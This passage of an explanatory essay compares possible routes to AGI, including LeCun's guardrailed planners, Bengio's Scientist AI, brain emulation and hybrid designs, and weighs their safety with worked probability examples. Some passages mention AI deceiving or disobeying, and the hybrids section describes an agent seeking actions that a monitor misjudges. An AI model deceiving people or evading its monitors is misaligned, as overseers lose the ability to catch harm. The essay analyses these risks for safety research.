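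This reason for safety is uncomfortable, because developers are working hard to remove it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own rating for this risk had already risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, similarly thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025).

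Language models may look worse than the other routes partly because people can examine them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let outsiders assess the agents they use internally. No one has built a superhuman cortical machine, so there are no incident reports about one.

### A cortex-like learner with a designed reward

Language models acquire a mixture of motives from human text, which their developers then try to correct. Engineers building a cortex-like learner would in principle have more control, because they would write its reward themselves. But Byrnes expects that if they just choose whatever reward impresses investors or gets a high score, the machine will be callously indifferent to human welfare.

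Byrnes thinks it is too pessimistic to say that nobody could predict whether an agent with simple built-in drives and a powerful world model would be safe. He argues that designers can choose the training environment and data as well as the reward, and may invent other methods, though he accepts that the problem is hard. There is almost no direct evidence, since Monty has no goals and no other cortical system is general enough for a realistic test.

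We also need to decide how safe a brain-like agent would have to be. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that perfect alignment is impossible in principle for a generally intelligent agent. A nursing-home robot, for example, needs to be creative, act without constant instructions and keep learning, but these same abilities would allow it to deceive or disobey. Learning could also erode the good behaviour it was built with. Minai would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we do with well-behaved people and trained animals.

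That standard is sensible for one robot but less reassuring for a machine that people can copy. If one action in a million were unacceptable and a million copies each took a thousand actions a day, there would be a thousand unacceptable actions every day. Copies would also tend to fail in the same circumstances, whereas nurses rarely all do badly on the same day.

### LeCun's world models with guardrails

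In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposed a system that learns a model of how the world works and plans by trying out actions in that model. It would predict a summary of what happens next rather than every detail, so a model of a street wouldn't have to predict the movement of each leaf. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop this approach.

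The system chooses the series of actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost, added up over the predicted future

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a mug. The short way passes close to a child and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10. The long way has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The totals are 12 and 5, so the robot goes the long way. A clever prompt couldn't make it take the short way, because the guardrail is part of the calculation that produces every action. LeCun therefore considers such systems safer than language models, whose training only makes bad outputs less likely.

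This calculation can fail if the world model, the guardrail costs or the guardrail definitions are wrong. If the child is under a blanket and the world model predicts an empty floor, the guardrail cost of the short way is zero and the robot takes it. If the designers set the guardrail cost at 1 instead of 10, the robot also takes the short way, because its total of 3 is the lowest. A programmer might manage to define "too close to a person", but "manipulating a customer" or "taking too much power" is much harder to define.

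LeCun's design also closely resembles Byrnes's account of the brain. Its fixed costs are like innate drives, and its trainable "critic", which learns to predict those costs, is like the Thought Assessors. In 2023 Byrnes argued that the design leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved, since LeCun hadn't explained which fixed costs would make the system care about people, or how to ensure that the critic learned them correctly.

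The best-known experiment is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in a laboratory it hadn't seen before. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that planning in a learned model can work. However, the planner only minimized the difference between the predicted scene and the picture, so the experiment didn't test guardrails.

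### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, would build AI without goals. In 2025 he and others proposed a "Scientist AI" in the paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the system would propose theories that explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions. The system would treat a sentence like "this drug is safe" as something a person wrote for reasons that need explaining, not as a fact. A language model that imitates text has no built-in way to separate what people say from what is true.

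The answer to a question about harm would average over all the theories that fit the evidence:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm if the theory is true) × P(theory, given the data)

Suppose an AI agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant, and three theories of the plant fit the data:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
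| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |

The total risk is 1.08%. If the plant blocks any action with a risk above 1%, it would block this change. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it, because that theory puts the risk at 0.1%. Bengio wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail in this way, and also to speed up research, including research on how to build safe agents.

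A system like this would have no reason to resist being switched off, but the case for it is still mostly theoretical. There are far too many possible theories to go through one by one, so a real version would have to approximate the sum. The approximation might be worst for theories like C, which are unlikely but matter most. Byrnes's objection to pure predictors, that hard thinking needs rewards, also applies here.

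A simpler problem is that someone could ask the Scientist AI which action is most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Together, the person and the AI would form an agent. Bengio's paper covers this danger, and a Scientist AI would need controls on who can use it and for what.

### Whole brain emulation

The proposals above all need some argument that an unfamiliar kind of mind will behave well. Emulation would avoid this by copying a mind that people already trust. An accurate enough copy would have the same memories, habits and conscience as the original. Only this route relies on equivalence to the original for safety, so the copy would have to behave as the original would in new situations as well as familiar ones.

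Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body in March 2026. The brain had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, copied from a wiring map of a real fly. Each model neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total reached a threshold. Without training on fly behaviour, the simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food, and Eon reported 91% accuracy on the behaviours it measured.

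Those were only a few of a fly's behaviours. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team had to infer how signals from the brain should move it, and some of the skill may come from that inferred connection rather than from the brain. The synapses also never change, so the fly can't learn or remember anything. This is the most important limitation for AGI, because a human emulation that couldn't learn or remember couldn't get through a morning's work.

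A larger map came out in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents it as the complete male fruit fly brain. According to Nexithon Technologies, the map has 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, and took about 44 person-years to check. Checking all the neurons in a human brain at the same rate would take 23 million person-years, so this route depends on automating nearly all of that work. Even in the fly map, only 40.1% of the connections are between two checked neurons. A wiring map also leaves out the rules by which synapses change.

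Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), though there are doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful. Training a model to match measurements differs from copying a brain, and it brings back the problem of how the model would behave in situations where nobody has measured the brain.

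An accurate emulation wouldn't necessarily stay safe. People can change when they gain power, and an emulated person could run at many times normal speed, copy themselves and edit their own mind. Emulation may also arrive too late to help. Researchers would probably understand the cortical algorithm before they could emulate a whole brain, and someone could then build a brain-like AGI without any particular person's character.

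### Hybrids

Engineers could combine these routes. A language model could propose plans while a Scientist AI estimates their risks, or language models could monitor a cortex-like learner. AI companies already use one model to check what another is doing.

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 20. If the misses are random, harm gets through in 1 task out of 20,000. But if the same training has led both models to overlook the same kind of harm, the monitor will miss every attempt, and the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. A capable agent might also look for actions that the monitor misjudges. Hybrids are therefore most useful when their parts have learned differently, which gives brain-like and other unusual designs some value even if none of them reaches AGI by itself.

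### How much safety do several routes buy?

Whether it is better to have more routes to safe AGI depends on who gets to choose between them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two routes, and that people have a 60% chance of finding a way to make each one safe.

| | At least one route is safe | Both routes are safe |
|---|---|---|
| The two are independent | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
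| Correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 48% |
| Perfect correlation | 60% | 60% |

The first column applies if society can choose the safe route and keep everyone off the other, because then one safe route is enough. The second column applies if anyone can build either kind of machine and a single unsafe one could cause a catastrophe. In that case, each new route lowers the chance of safety, from 60% with one route to 36% with two independent routes and under 8% with five.

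Reality may lie in between, since a safe AGI might help to defend people against unsafe ones. Let *d* be the chance that such a defence succeeds. For the independent routes, there is a 48% chance that exactly one is safe, so

chance of a good outcome = 36% + 48% × *d*

If *d* is one half, the result is 60%, the same as with a single route. A second route therefore helps only if the defence is more likely to work than to fail.

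The routes probably aren't independent either. A cortex-like learner and LeCun's planner both need a written objective that captures what people want. Language models and brain-like systems both depend on training that carries over to new situations. Every developer faces competitors who might skip the safety work. Byrnes also suggests that there may be one best algorithm for working things out and getting them done, just as several people separately invented what is now the standard fast method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. He doesn't consider this a strong argument, but if he is right, the other routes may only buy time.

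Spreading research over several routes reduces the risk of relying on one that fails, but each route gets less attention. Suppose that putting all the safety effort into one route gives it a 60% chance of being safe, while splitting the effort between two gives each an independent 40% chance. The chance that at least one is safe then rises slightly, to 64%. If splitting the effort leaves each with only a 35% chance, the combined chance falls to 58%. The break-even point is about 37% for each route.

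Neglecting one route does more harm when every route has to turn out well. Suppose an unsafe design has a 10% chance of turning out well with no safety effort. Concentrating on the other route then gives a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance that both turn out well, while splitting the effort gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. This supports Byrnes's position of preparing for brain-like AGI in case someone builds it. He doesn't recommend building it, and he thinks many more people should be working on the safety of every plausible design. The argument applies to research that makes a route safer, not to research that makes a dangerous route easier to build.

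### Should researchers publish the cortical algorithm?

Byrnes would like researchers to understand the brain's innate drives before they understand how the cortex learns. Knowing how compassion works would help designers choose a better reward, whereas a working cortical algorithm would help anyone who wanted to build a powerful machine, whatever its reward. Byrnes also thinks people greatly overestimate how much about the brain they would need to know to build one. If so, a few good papers on the cortex could bring such a machine much closer.

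Brain mapping is a difficult case because a full map would cover both the brain's learning algorithms and its social instincts. Byrnes argued for mapping in 2023. He expected engineers to find powerful learning algorithms with or without a map, since useful algorithms can be reinvented. But he thought people were unlikely to guess how human social instincts work without studying the brain, because those instincts are products of our particular evolution. Marblestone also wants large mapping projects, to test his theory of the brain's training signals.

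Others see little reason for secrecy. The Thousand Brains Project publishes its code and plans, which makes sense if Hawkins is right that a cortex without the older brain has no dangerous goals. Secrecy would also protect less if O'Reilly is right that engineers already have a good version of the cortical learning rule. If a few companies kept the design of a brain-like machine to themselves, outside researchers couldn't check whether it was safe.

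Hawkins's reason is the weakest of these, because anyone who downloads a cortical algorithm can add goals to it. The point about outside checks is stronger, but it doesn't require publishing everything to everyone. Reviewers can examine a system under an agreement, as METR has done with language models. But Byrnes can't warn people about this route without also advertising it, because his essays tell ambitious engineers that the brain's algorithm is simpler than most neuroscientists think and that machines based on it could be extremely powerful.

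The two kinds of research are often hard to separate. Safety researchers could use an experiment like O'Reilly's on mouse synapses to learn how a brain-like machine might form its values, but anyone else could use it to learn how to train one. The distinction matters little so far, because neither Monty nor any other published cortical system is capable enough to be dangerous. It would matter more if a small system began to improve quickly as its builders enlarged it. They would have to decide what to withhold before announcing the result, because they couldn't take back a learning rule short enough to fit on a page.
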